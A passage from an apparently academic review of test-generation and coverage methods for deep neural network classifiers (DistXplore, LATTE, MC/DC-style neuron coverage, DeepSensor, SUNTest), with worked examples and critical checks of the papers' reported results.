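*DLFuzz* (2018) describes the tool of that name, which Guo, Tao and Huang later compared with DeepSA. The tool records an error when altering an image changes the model's prediction, so it needs no label and, unlike DeepXplore, no second model. But it is designed to increase neuron coverage, which does not rise when an already active neuron moves further from its value on the original image.

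### Towards an image of another class

The opposite search is older than DeepXplore. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start with a source image s and a guide image g from another class, and look for the image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(g)‖², with no pixel of x more than δ from the same pixel of s

Here φ(x) is the activation vector of x in a chosen layer. Sabour and colleagues usually set δ to 10 on a scale of 255. The formula contains no class label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks, notes that the method needs only a target image and a layer. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) presents a simpler version that repeatedly follows the gradient and accepts any activation vector as its target, including one that doesn't come from a real image.

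In the two-neuron model, a guide with hidden values h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 1.4 has the answer B. Moving the seed (0.75, 0.70) towards this guide lowers h₁ and raises h₂, so the answer changes to B by design, not by chance, and the search ends at h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 1.0. But a guide with h₁ = 1.6 and h₂ = 1.8 also has the answer B, and moving towards it raises both values. That search ends at h₁ = 1.2 and h₂ = 1.0, where the answer is still A.

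Sabour and colleagues mainly used the 4,096-neuron layer FC7, the last hidden layer of Caffenet, a network that classifies ImageNet pictures. For 100 random pairs of images, Caffenet never gave the altered image its source's class, and it gave the guide's class in 95% of cases. Other networks gave the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases. On average, 54% of the images made with one network were also misclassified by the others, but usually not as the guide's class.

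The altered images' activations also looked ordinary. In 71% of the pairs for Caffenet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in FC7 among training images of the guide's class. A tester measuring surprise in that layer would therefore tend to miss these mistakes, but might detect them in an earlier layer. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the activations, the pictures looked more like the source at lower layers and more like the guide at higher ones.

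### What a successful match says about the layer

If two images have exactly the same activations in a layer, and no connection bypasses that layer, the later layers produce the same output for both. The difference between the images was lost at or before that layer, so retraining only the later layers could not restore it. Real matches are approximate, so Sabour and colleagues report the distance from the altered image's activations to the guide's, divided by the distance from the source's to the guide's. A ratio of 1 means the activations got no closer to the guide's, and 0 means they match exactly.

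They also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights. In the table, the "random" rows are for networks with their usual random starting weights, and the "orthonormal" rows are for networks whose random weight vectors are at right angles to one another.

| Layer | Weights | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer | Trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Second convolutional layer | Orthonormal | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
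| Second convolutional layer | Random | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| FC7 | Trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7 | Orthonormal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7 | Random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Making an input's activations match another's is much harder in an early layer than in a late one. In FC7, it is as easy in the untrained orthonormal network as in the trained one. A tester who changes a picture of a car until its activations match those of a dog has therefore not shown that training taught the model to confuse cars with dogs, because the network's structure may be enough to make such matches possible. Comparing how much change different pairs of classes need would be more informative than any single match.

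The search did not always work. For some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, Sabour and colleagues had to raise δ until traces of the guide became visible. After they adapted Caffenet to recognise photographic styles, the search in FC7 often stopped far from the guide, although it still worked on the final class scores. A failed search at one layer is not evidence that the model handles the source image safely, because the search may still succeed at another layer.

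### DistXplore and the distribution of a whole class

A single guide may be a poor example of its class. DistXplore, a tool that Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DistXplore*, introduced, instead moves a set of images from one class towards the distribution of another class. It measures the distance between two sets X and Y by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(X, Y) = mean of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 2 · mean of k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + mean of k(yᵢ, yⱼ)

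The function k measures the similarity of two vectors. It is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 along a bell curve as the distance between them grows. The first and last terms are the average similarities within each set, and the middle term is the average similarity between the sets.

Suppose each image has a single value, k(a, b) = e^(−(a − b)²/2), and the target set is {2, 3}. The set {0, 1} has an MMD of 1.16 from the target, and {1, 2} has 0.43. The set {2, 2} still has 0.20 because it lacks the target's spread, although both its members match a member of the target. Only {2, 3} has an MMD of zero, so a search that reduces MMD cannot reach zero by making every image imitate the same guide.

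DistXplore computes MMD from the final scores before softmax (ten values per image when there are ten classes), so it compares outputs more than hidden activations. Wang and colleagues leave other layers for future work. DistXplore searches with a genetic algorithm in which each member of the population is a set of 100 images.

1. Take 100 training images of the source class, say 4s, and make 100 altered versions of the whole set.
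2. Compute the MMD between each set and 100 training images of the target class, say 9s.
3. Keep the best set unchanged.
4. Replace each of the others by combining two good sets image by image, then altering a few of the images by a shift, a rotation, a change of brightness or the like, within fixed limits.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to 30 times.

The method does not require gradients, but one run can score up to 300,000 images, and with ten classes it takes 90 runs to cover every pair of different source and target classes.

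Wang and colleagues wanted to find errors that existing defences would miss. One defence, Attack as Defense, measures how easily an attack can change the prediction for an input, because adversarial examples sit close to a decision boundary. Averaged over the ten models they tested, it detected 43% of DistXplore's errors, compared with 94% of those from PGD, a standard attack, and 69% of those from a fuzzer guided by likelihood-based surprise. This makes sense, because changing the prediction for an image with the scores of an ordinary 9 is no easier than changing it for a real 9.

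DistXplore also found more errors than the other testing tools on all eight models for which Wang and colleagues report counts. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, it found about 30,000 errors in 10 minutes, while the surprise-guided fuzzer found about 13,700 in 49 minutes. It was weaker for LeNet-5 on MNIST, where it found an error for only 89% of the seeds, compared with 96% for the surprise-guided fuzzer. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because a set of images can come close to the target as a whole without every image in it becoming an error.

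People also checked 10,000 erroneous images per model, and DistXplore reports that at least 95% were valid on every dataset. On two text tasks with the language model BERT, a defence that detected 94% to 99% of the errors from two existing attacks detected only 19% and 22% of DistXplore's.

For retraining, Wang and colleagues used sets from different stages of the search as well as the final ones. They tested the retrained models on errors from four types of tool, including DistXplore itself. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 0.64 over the four types, compared with 0.53 for the next best method. The accuracy they report, 0.83, equals the model's accuracy on just one of the types. Without DistXplore's own errors, the averages are 0.65 and 0.59, a smaller lead. Varying the target class mattered more than varying the stage. For LeNet-4 on MNIST, accuracy was 0.81 when both varied, 0.76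 with all target classes at one stage, and 0.61 with one target class at many stages.

### LATTE and a generator's latent space

In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) also move an image towards examples of other classes, which they call anchors. Their tool, LATTE, moves the image in the latent space, or internal coordinates, of a separate image-generating model. Unlike the search by Sabour and colleagues, it never reads the hidden layers of the model under test. Two images that are close in the generator's latent space may have very different activations in the model under test.

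The generator is a VQ-VAE. Its encoder compresses an image into a list of vectors, a quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned table, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. LATTE encodes the seed and the anchor, divides the line between their encodings into ten equal steps, and moves E steps from the seed towards the anchor. If a coordinate is 0.2 for the seed and 1.2 for the anchor, the default E = 3 gives 0.5. The quantiser and decoder then produce the test image. Each pair of seed and anchor yields one test, and LATTE doesn't need to compute gradients or search repeatedly to generate it.

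Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with SINVAD and Mimicry, two other tools that search a generator's latent space. The table shows the average number of failures from 100 seeds for one network per dataset. A failure is any image for which the model's prediction differs from its prediction for the seed.

| Dataset and network | SINVAD | Mimicry | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 298 | 2,314 | 2,875 |
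| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 684 | 4,287 | 5,513 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 815 | 5,429 | 6,284 |

LATTE was also the fastest, taking about 8 seconds for 10,000 MNIST images, compared with 39 seconds for Mimicry. But its failure rate is uncertain because the paper gives the budget as 10,000 images per seed in one place and 10,000 in total in another, so 2,875 failures could be 0.3% of the images or 29%. A later experiment with the same default setting found over 4,300 failures for the same LeNet-5.

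In a second experiment, an image counted as a failure if two models disagreed on it. With 10,000 generated images, LATTE caused 4,726 disagreements on Fashion-MNIST and 4,991 on SVHN. CIT4DNN, a tool that tries combinations of latent coordinates, caused 2,696 on Fashion-MNIST and 2,463 on SVHN.

Whether these are real mistakes depends on what the images show. Duan and colleagues used DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, to measure how far each test had drifted from its seed. On MNIST, the average drift was 0.112 for LATTE, 0.135 for SINVAD and 0.159 for Mimicry, where 0 means no change. They did not have people label the images. Riccio and Tonella found that generated images can lose their seed's label, and this concern applies especially to an image being changed from a 4 towards a 9. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that a changed prediction need not be an error, and they found that the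 images increasingly resembled the anchor when E exceeded 5.

The experiments start at E = 1, so we don't know how many predictions change at E = 0, when the generator only compresses and rebuilds the seed. Some of the failures may come from distortions the generator introduces in that process.

### Choosing a direction

The methods need different kinds of access and material.

| Method | Direction | Needs from the model under test | Other needs |
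|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFeature's fuzzer | Away from the seed | Feature maps and gradients | The seed's label |
| Search by Sabour and colleagues | Towards one image | One layer's activations and gradients | A guide image |
| DistXplore | Towards a class | Final scores | Labelled training images |
| LATTE | Towards one image, in the generator's latent space | Predictions | A trained generator and anchor images |

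Moving away from the seed suits a tester who has no particular mistake in mind, because the image can end up in any class. A tester who wants to check for a specific mistake, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign, needs to move towards the other class instead. The tester can then choose the pair of classes whose confusion would do the most harm.

The failures probably also differ in how confident the model is. The searches by Sabour and colleagues and by DistXplore target activations or scores typical of the wrong class, so they should produce confident mistakes, which output-based selection tends to miss. LATTE stops a third of the way to its anchor. On MNIST, Duan and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were more evenly spread on LATTE's images than on those from the other tools, so DeepGini would rank many of LATTE's images near the top. None of these papers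 compares the two directions on the same model with the same limit on pixel changes, so it isn't known which finds more failures.

A search away from the seed can stall where ReLU outputs zero for the neurons, because the gradient there is also zero. It can also reach its pixel limit without changing the model's answer, as in three of the four outcomes for the two-neuron model. A search towards another class stalls when it cannot reach the guide's activations, and trying a different guide or a later layer may fix this.

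If the pixel limit is too loose, the two searches fail in different ways. Moving the activations away from the seed's can turn the image into noise that nobody could label. The search towards another class can go as far as reproducing the guide itself, which is a valid image but belongs to the guide's class, so the model's new answer is correct.

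## Pairs of inputs that isolate one neuron's effect on the next layer

A search that moves an image's activations towards or away from those of another image changes many neurons at once, so a tester who finds a failure doesn't know which neuron mattered. Engineers who test aircraft software have a similar problem when several conditions determine one decision. They use pairs of tests in which only one condition changes, a method called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

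Suppose a flight computer should extend the spoilers, the panels that slow a plane after landing, only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system.

| Test | Wheels on the ground | System armed | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | No |
| 3 | True | False | No |

Tests 1 and 2 show that the wheel condition can change the outcome by itself, and tests 1 and 3 show the same for the arming condition. Testing only "both true" and "both false" would also cover both values of each condition and both outcomes, but those two tests would give the same results if the programmer had written "or" instead of "and". Test 2 would reveal that mistake, because the spoilers would extend in the air.

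According to *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases* (2025), standards for the most critical software in aircraft, cars, trains and medical devices require MC/DC. Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many aviation developers consider MC/DC difficult and far too expensive.

### From logical conditions to neurons

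In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to neural networks, treating a neuron in one layer as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. They replaced "true" and "false" with the neuron's sign, which is positive if its weighted sum before ReLU is zero or more, and negative otherwise.

Two inputs cover a pair of neurons if certain activations change from one input to the other while certain others stay fixed. Sun and colleagues define four versions of this criterion.

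| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | Changes sign | Keep their signs | Changes sign |
| Value-sign (VS) | Changes value, keeps its sign | Keep their signs | Changes sign |
| Sign-value (SV) | Changes sign | Keep their signs | Changes value, keeps its sign |
| Value-value (VV) | Changes value, keeps its sign | Keep their signs | Changes value, keeps its sign |

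The tester decides how large a change of value has to be. In the experiments, the decision neuron's sum had to at least double for SV and grow at least fivefold for VV. Coverage is then

(number of neuron pairs that some two tests cover) ÷ (number of neuron pairs)

Full SS coverage implies full neuron coverage, because a decision neuron that changes sign must be active for one of the two inputs. A group of neurons can also serve as a condition or a decision, but every neuron in it must change sign.

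An example network from the paper has two inputs and three neurons in its first hidden layer. One neuron in the next layer computes the weighted sum d before applying ReLU.

h₁ = max(0, 4·x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, −2·x₂), h₃ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

d = 2·h₁ − 7·h₂ + h₃

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.1) | 0 (sum −0.1) | 0.2 | 0 (sum −0.1) | −1.4 |
| (0.25, −0.1) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 (sum −0.35) | 0.4 |

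Between these inputs, h₁ switches on, h₂ and h₃ keep their signs, and d goes from negative to positive. The inputs therefore give SS coverage of the neuron pair h₁ and d. The outputs of h₂ and h₃ also happen to be the same for both inputs, so only h₁ can have changed d.

### Finding the pairs

Random changes to an input rarely flip one chosen neuron's sign without also flipping a neighbour's, so the tester has to compute suitable inputs. In a ReLU network, once the activation pattern (which neurons are active) is fixed, every neuron's value is a linear function of the pixels. Sun and colleagues can therefore compute the inputs with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints.

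1. Run the model on an existing image and record its activation pattern.
2. Write down the pattern that the new image should have. The signs of the condition neuron and the decision neuron flip, while those of the other neurons in the condition neuron's layer and in all earlier layers stay the same.
3. Turn the pattern into constraints. The sum of each active neuron must be at least zero, and the sum of each inactive one must be below zero.
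4. Ask a solver for the image that meets the constraints with the smallest possible change to any one pixel.

Starting from (0, −0.1) in the small network, the solver would return about (0.067, −0.033), where d is exactly zero and so counts as positive. This input is much closer to the start than (0.25, −0.1).

The search is sure to return an input pair only if one exists for the chosen pattern, though Sun and colleagues write that it returns a pair whenever one exists. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) explains that linear programming needs one particular pattern in advance, although inputs with other signs in the earlier layers might also flip the neuron.

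Their tool, DeepConcolic, adds a way to choose where to start. Concolic testing, borrowed from ordinary software testing, alternates between concrete runs on actual inputs and symbolic analysis, which treats the input as an unknown to solve for. DeepConcolic runs the model on its existing tests and, for a given decision neuron, finds the condition neuron whose sum is closest to zero, since that sign should be the easiest to flip. It then solves for a new image and keeps it if it is close enough to an image with a known label. It repeats this until it has covered every neuron pair or used up its budget.

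Linear programming does not work for smooth activation functions such as tanh, and it is too slow for very large networks, so Sun, Huang and colleagues use a gradient search in these cases. The search makes a second image with FGSM, a one-step attack. It then moves this image back towards the original if too many other neurons have changed sign, and further away if not. The search follows the gradient of the network's output, whereas DeepFeature's attack follows the gradient of an activation difference.

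### Coverage and adversarial examples

The main experiment used ten fully connected MNIST networks with three to five hidden layers, between 152 and 378 hidden neurons, and at least 97% accuracy. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the ten.

| Criterion | Coverage reached | Test pairs that were adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| SS | 86.7% to 100% | 5.8% to 18.9% |
| VS | 99.1% to 100% | 5.0% to 15.8% |
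| SV | 98.3% to 100% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
| VV | 93.9% to 100% | 4.5% to 21.1% |

SS coverage fell below 90% in only three networks, all with five hidden layers, and neuron pairs deeper in the network tended to be harder to cover. High VV coverage was easier to reach because Sun and colleagues, to save time, did not specify how much the condition neuron's value had to change. Two inputs that meet the other requirements can therefore cover the decision neuron paired with every neuron in the previous layer.

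They used the gradient search for larger networks. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, it reached over 90% SS coverage. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the published version of the paper, reports that 84.36% of the generated tests were adversarial. On VGG16, a large ImageNet network, they sampled 2,000 condition-decision pairs and used groups of neurons as conditions. 10.5% of the tests were adversarial with groups of up to 0.1% of a layer, and 14.6% were with groups of up to 1%. The smaller groups led to adversarial examples with smaller pixel changes.

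The search, rather than the criterion, may explain most of the 84%. It starts from an adversarial attack and then follows the gradient of the output, so it would probably produce many adversarial examples whichever neurons it was trying to flip. DeepConcolic's results also suggest that the search matters a great deal. With linear programming and a limit of 0.3 on the change to any pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), only 0.02% of its SS tests on MNIST and 0.36% on CIFAR-10 were adversarial. More of its tests for plain neuron coverage were adversarial (13.93% and 0.79%). The numbers are not directly comparable with the 84%, because the networks and starting images differed from those in the other paper and DeepConcolic tested only some of the neurons for SS coverage. But a gap this large is hard to explain by the criterion, which both papers used.

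Sun, Huang and colleagues also tested whether SS coverage reflects the variety of a test set. They measured coverage for the MNIST test images of 0 alone, then of 0 and 1, and so on up to all ten digits. Neuron coverage was above 90% with 0 alone, while SS coverage rose steadily with each added digit but was still low with all ten. They interpret this rise as evidence that SS coverage is sensitive to meaningful differences between inputs. But each new digit also added about a thousand images, and the number of possible input pairs grows even faster than the number of images, so coverage might have risen without any new digits. Comparing one-digit and ten-digit sets of equal size would show whether the variety of digits affects SS coverage.

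*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes 200 test sets for a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Each set had 1,000 images, but the share of adversarial images varied. The rank correlation between that share and SS coverage was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to have lower coverage.

### Does a pair isolate a cause?

Sun and colleagues describe their criteria as the first to capture and quantify causal relationships inside a network. A causal claim would be justified in the spoiler example because each condition is either true or false. If the arming condition stays the same, only the wheels can have changed the outcome. But a neuron can keep its sign while its value changes, and the next layer receives the value, so neurons whose signs stay the same may also contribute to the change in the next layer.

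Sun and colleagues explain their criteria with four examples on the small network, which show how much this matters. The change in the decision neuron's sum is the total of each neuron's weight times its change in value, so we can separate the condition neuron's contribution exactly from that of the others.

| Criterion | Inputs | Condition | Decision neuron's sum | Change due to the condition | Change due to other neurons |
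|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) | h₁ | 0.8 to −14 | −0.8 | −14 |
| VS | (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1) | h₁ and h₂ as a group | 8 to −0.5 | +0.5 | −9 |
| SV | (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1) | h₁ | 12 to 2.1 | +0.9 | −10.8 |
| VV | (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5) | h₁ | 8 to 2.7 | +0.1 | −5.4 |

In the SS example, h₁ switches off, but this alone would lower the sum only to zero, which still counts as positive. The sum turns negative because h₂, which has a weight of −7, rises from 0 to 2. In the other three examples, the condition pushes the sum in the opposite direction from its actual change, yet all four examples meet the definitions.

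These examples are only illustrations. The solver's preference for small pixel changes should keep the other neurons' values closer together, but it does not remove the problem. For the solver's answer above, (0.067, −0.033), d rises by 1.4, of which h₁ accounts for 0.47 and h₂ for 0.93. In the nearest suitable input, several neurons often each contribute a little to the change, so the pair does not isolate one neuron's effect.

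Holding the signs fixed ensures that no neuron other than the condition switches on or off, and that neurons inactive for both inputs contribute nothing to the change. A stricter rule could also require the condition neuron's own contribution to be enough to flip the decision neuron. The pair (0, −0.1) and (0.25, −0.1) passes, since −1.4 + 1.8 is positive, but the solver's answer fails, since −1.4 + 0.47 is negative. This requirement is linear for SS coverage, so the solver could handle it as one more constraint.

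Even a clean pair gives the tester less information than MC/DC does in ordinary software. The direct effect of h₁ on d is its weight, 2, which anyone with access to the model can look up. The pair adds evidence that the network can reach a state where this effect decides whether d is active, but it does not show that h₁ affects the network's answer. In the MNIST experiment, between 81% and 94% of the SS test pairs were not adversarial examples, presumably because the flip did not change the prediction in most of them.

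### Too many pairs

The number of neuron pairs between two fully connected layers is the product of their sizes. The largest of the ten MNIST networks has only 378 hidden neurons but 22,852 pairs between neighbouring hidden layers. Sun and colleagues measured between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds per run of the solver on a laptop, so one run for each of those pairs would take about four and a half hours. VGG16's last two hidden layers have 4,096 neurons each, or 16.8 million pairs. Even if the solver could handle a network of that size, running it on every pair would take more than six months at one second per pair.

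To reduce the number of pairs, testers can keep only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights for each decision neuron. This reduces the 22,852 pairs to 3,020, and on the MNIST networks it gave similar coverage and similar shares of adversarial examples. However, the size of a weight is not a reliable measure of influence because, like neuron sensitivity, it depends partly on the arbitrary scale of each ReLU neuron's weights. Testers can also treat whole feature maps as conditions and decisions, as *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) does for large models. This leaves far fewer pairs to cover, but testers no longer learn about single neurons.

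Some comparisons have left out these criteria because of the computation they require. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* excluded them from its main experiments and ran only the small check on VGG-16. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the criteria assume a network whose layers follow one another in sequence, and so do not carry over to recurrent or attention networks. In an attention layer, the weights between positions depend on the input, so two inputs can differ both in their values and in how strongly one value affects the next.

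## Finding the neurons and layers behind a fragile decision

In MC/DC testing, the tester chooses a neuron and looks for a pair of inputs that switches it. A tester who has already found a failure starts instead with the two inputs, a seed and an altered copy that look alike but get different answers from the model, and wants to know which neurons or layers account for the change.

### Three kinds of evidence

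The simplest evidence that a neuron contributes to a fragile decision is that its value differs between the two inputs, which neuron sensitivity measures. Better evidence is that this difference predicts failure across many pairs of inputs. The most direct evidence comes from disabling the neuron, or restoring the value it had for the seed input, and checking whether the answer changes.

A neuron can pass the first two tests and fail the third. For example, we can add a neuron h₃ = max(0, 10·x₁ − 5) to the earlier model, which has h₁ = max(0, 4·x₁ − 2) and h₂ = max(0, 4·x₂ − 2). The score of class A is now h₁ + h₃, and the score of class B is h₂ + h₃. The model classifies the seed (0.7, 0.75) as B and its altered copy (0.8, 0.75) as A.

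| Neuron | Value for the seed | Value for the copy | Copy's answer with the seed's value restored | Copy's answer with the neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.8 | 1.2 | B | B |
| h₂ | 1.0 | 1.0 | A | A |
| h₃ | 2.0 | 3.0 | A | A |

The neuron h₃ changes the most. If the tester's alterations raise x₁ by varying amounts, the change in h₃ will also predict failure, because larger increases in x₁ move more seeds from B to A. But h₃ adds the same amount to both scores, so changing it directly doesn't affect the answer, and h₁ alone accounts for the switch from B to A.

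Setting a neuron to zero tests whether a decision depends on it, while restoring its earlier value tests whether it accounts for the difference between two particular inputs. On the seed, setting h₂ to zero changes the answer from B to A, but restoring h₂ would change nothing because it has the same value for both inputs. DeepFeature's ranking of feature maps tests neither, because its attack disturbs all the maps at once.

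### DeepSensor and each neuron's share of the loss

*Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepSensor, a tool that measures how much each neuron contributes to a worse prediction. It calculates how much a small change to an input raises the model's loss, which for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right class. It divides this rise among the neurons using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players.

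Let Δ(s) be the rise in loss when only the neurons in a set s are working and all others are at zero. The Shapley value of neuron n is

ψ(n) = Σ over sets s containing n of [(|s| − 1)! · (|N| − |s|)! ÷ |N|!] · [Δ(s) − Δ(s without n)]

where |s| is the number of neurons in s and |N| is the number in the network. This is the average effect of switching n on, over all the orders in which one could switch on the neurons one by one. (The expanded formula for the change in loss in the paper has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake.)

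In the three-neuron model, suppose B is the right answer. The alteration raises the loss by 0.29 when h₁ works alone, by 0.20 when h₁ and h₂ work together, and not at all when h₂ works alone. The Shapley value of h₁ is therefore the average of 0.29 and 0.20, or about 0.25. For h₂ it is the average of 0 and −0.09, or about −0.05. For h₃ it is correctly zero, unlike the neuron sensitivity. The three values add up to 0.20, the total rise in loss.

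Jin and colleagues call a neuron "excitable" if its value exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. They use particle swarm optimisation to search for images that excite as many neurons as possible.

1. Make 100 randomly altered copies of the seed, called particles.
2. For each particle, compute the share of the network's neurons that are excitable.
3. Move each particle's pixels partly in their previous direction, partly towards the best version of that particle so far, and partly towards the best version of any particle.
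4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, or until every neuron is excitable.

The exact calculation is infeasible for any real network. LeNet-5 has 268 neurons by their count, so each neuron belongs to 2²⁶⁷ sets of neurons, a number with 81 digits. Yet they report making 100 test images for LeNet-5 in 260 seconds. They must have used an approximation but don't describe one.

The 0.5 threshold raises another difficulty. In DeepSensor's VGG16 example, a test image excites 37% of 12,426 neurons, or about 4,600. If each has a value above 0.5, their values add up to more than 2,300. By comparison, a loss of just 16 means that the right class has a probability of about one in nine million. Either large negative values cancel most of this sum, or the values are on a different scale. DeepSensor's numbers may therefore lack the properties that make Shapley values attractive.

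The idea behind the tool came from 500 pairs of images, each made up of a 9 and an altered version that the model misclassified. The altered versions excited many more neurons. This is nearly true by definition, because Shapley values divide up the rise in loss, and a misclassified altered image usually has a much higher loss than its original.

The experiments compare DeepSensor with DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepHunter. The table gives results for the smallest and largest of the networks used in every experiment.

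| Measure | Network | DeepSensor | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors from 1,000 seeds over 20 rounds | LeNet-5 | 18,349 | 18,323 |
| | ResNet-50 | 13,042 | 12,985 |
| Different wrong classes per seed | LeNet-5 | 2.91 | 2.47 |
| | ResNet-50 | 2.01 | 1.59 |
| Errors among 1,000 tests, overfitted model | LeNet-5 | 979 | 898 |
| | ResNet-50 | 805 | 611 |
| Errors among 1,000 tests, 10% polluted training data | LeNet-5 | 757 | 204 |
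| | ResNet-50 | 511 | 83 |

DeepSensor found only slightly more errors than the best competitor on well-trained models, but the errors were more varied. Its largest lead was on models with polluted training data, where Jin and colleagues had stamped a small patch on some images and given them all the same wrong label. These counts are puzzling, though, because DeepXplore caused 894 errors in 1,000 tests on the well-trained LeNet-5 and only 74 on the polluted one, even though the two models were about equally accurate. Jin and colleagues may have counted only errors related to the patch, but they don't say so.

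They also compared the ten most excitable neurons for DeepSensor's images with those for three attacks, PGD, JSMA and DeepFool. They report that DeepSensor's neurons cover almost all of the attacks' neurons, and that the three attacks mostly use different neurons. These claims cannot both hold in a strong form, because three attacks with no neurons in common would have thirty between them, and DeepSensor's ten could cover at most a third of those.

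The Shapley value is better evidence than a raw activation difference because it depends on disabling neurons. But it averages over states that never occur in use, in which about half the network is switched off. Jin and colleagues did not run a more direct test, which would restore the most excitable neurons to their seed values and check whether the network gives the right answer again.

### Suspicious neurons

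To debug ordinary software, engineers often count how many passing and failing tests run each line of code. A line that runs in most failing tests and few passing ones is suspicious. *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (2025), by Guo, Tao and colleagues, applies this method to neurons and uses the result to guide a test input generator called SUNTest.

They run the model on its training images and record when each neuron in the last hidden layer is active. Each neuron has its own threshold, based on the values it takes most often. One of the three standard formulas they tried, Tarantula, gives the suspicion score

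f ÷ (f + p)

where f is the share of misclassified images for which the neuron is active, and p is the same share for correctly classified images. Suppose that a neuron is active for 80% of the errors and 20% of the correct answers. Its score is 0.8. A neuron that is active for 90% of both scores only 0.5. SUNTest treats the top 10% of neurons as suspicious.

A high score means that the neuron's activity predicts failure, not that the neuron causes it. If a digit classifier makes most of its mistakes on 8s, any neuron that responds to closed loops will score high, even if it detects them perfectly.

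Guo and colleagues therefore also reversed the signs of the suspicious neurons' weights, which reverses each neuron's effect rather than removing it, and measured the error rate on five mixtures of ordinary and adversarial images. Reversing the top 10% reduced the error rate by an average of 2.90 percentage points across eight models. Their scores also did better than two other ways of ranking neurons.

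Nearly all of this improvement came from the adversarial images. In the sets with 80% ordinary images, the error rate fell by an average of only 0.4 points and rose for two of the eight models. In the sets with only adversarial images, it fell by 6.2 points. Those images are a poor test because the models already got almost all of them wrong, so a change could spoil few correct answers. Even random guesses among ten classes would be wrong only 90% of the time. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, reversing 60% of the neurons reduced errors on the adversarial images from 97.7% to 85.1%, which looks like a successful repair, but it raised errors on the mostly ordinary set from 32.2% to 95.1%.

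Without a comparison with random neurons, the experiment gives weak support to the claim that the suspicious neurons cause errors. The pattern was similar on three text classifiers built on BERT. Reversing the top 4% of neurons lowered errors by 0.1 or 0.2 points on ordinary film reviews and by 3.8 to 5.1 points on the most heavily attacked set.

### Steering generation with suspicion

SUNTest changes a seed with ordinary alterations, such as noise, blur, rotation and shifts. If the prediction changes, it records a failure. Otherwise, it keeps the altered image for the next round if the following score has risen:

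(sum of the values of the suspicious neurons, using a random 80% of them) + (distance to the nearest failure found so far)

The first term raises the activation of neurons that tend to be active in errors. The second, which SUNTest adds once it has found a failure, is meant to make the failures varied. But as printed, the second term's formula adds up the layer's values for each image before comparing the totals. Two images with activations (0, 3) and (3, 0) would then be at distance zero, although they have no active neuron in common. SUNTest also records how often each kind of alteration has raised the score and produced new types of error, and favours the most successful kinds.

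Guo and colleagues compared SUNTest with DLFuzz, ADAPT and RobOT, using 200 seeds, five rounds and six ways of choosing the seeds. Out of at most 1,000 images per run, SUNTest found on average 100 more failures than DLFuzz, 117 more than RobOT and 311 more than ADAPT. It also found 29 to 81 more types of error. But when DeepGini chose the seeds from the model's outputs, DLFuzz, an older generator, found 130 more failures than SUNTest. That combination was therefore the best choice for finding many failures.

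SUNTest's images also differ more from real ones than DLFuzz's do. On a standard automatic measure where lower scores mean closer to real images, SUNTest scored between 53 and 70 and DLFuzz between 2 and 4. Guo and colleagues point out that rotating or brightening an image raises the score without changing what the image shows. This is true of mild changes, but these can again add up over five rounds.

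### NSGen and decision paths in words

Different neurons often respond to the same thing. If an altered copy of a bird picture activates one feather detector instead of another, the activation vector changes, but the basis for the decision may stay the same. Huang, Sun and colleagues, who are not the group behind NSS and DeepFeature, try to avoid this problem in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing* (2024) by comparing descriptions of the neurons. Their tool, NSGen, has four steps.

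1. For each neuron, here a convolutional filter, find the 15 images that activate it most, and mark the regions responsible. A captioning model, trained on human descriptions of 20,000 neurons, then writes a phrase for what those regions show. It prefers phrases that fit this neuron much better than they fit neurons in general.
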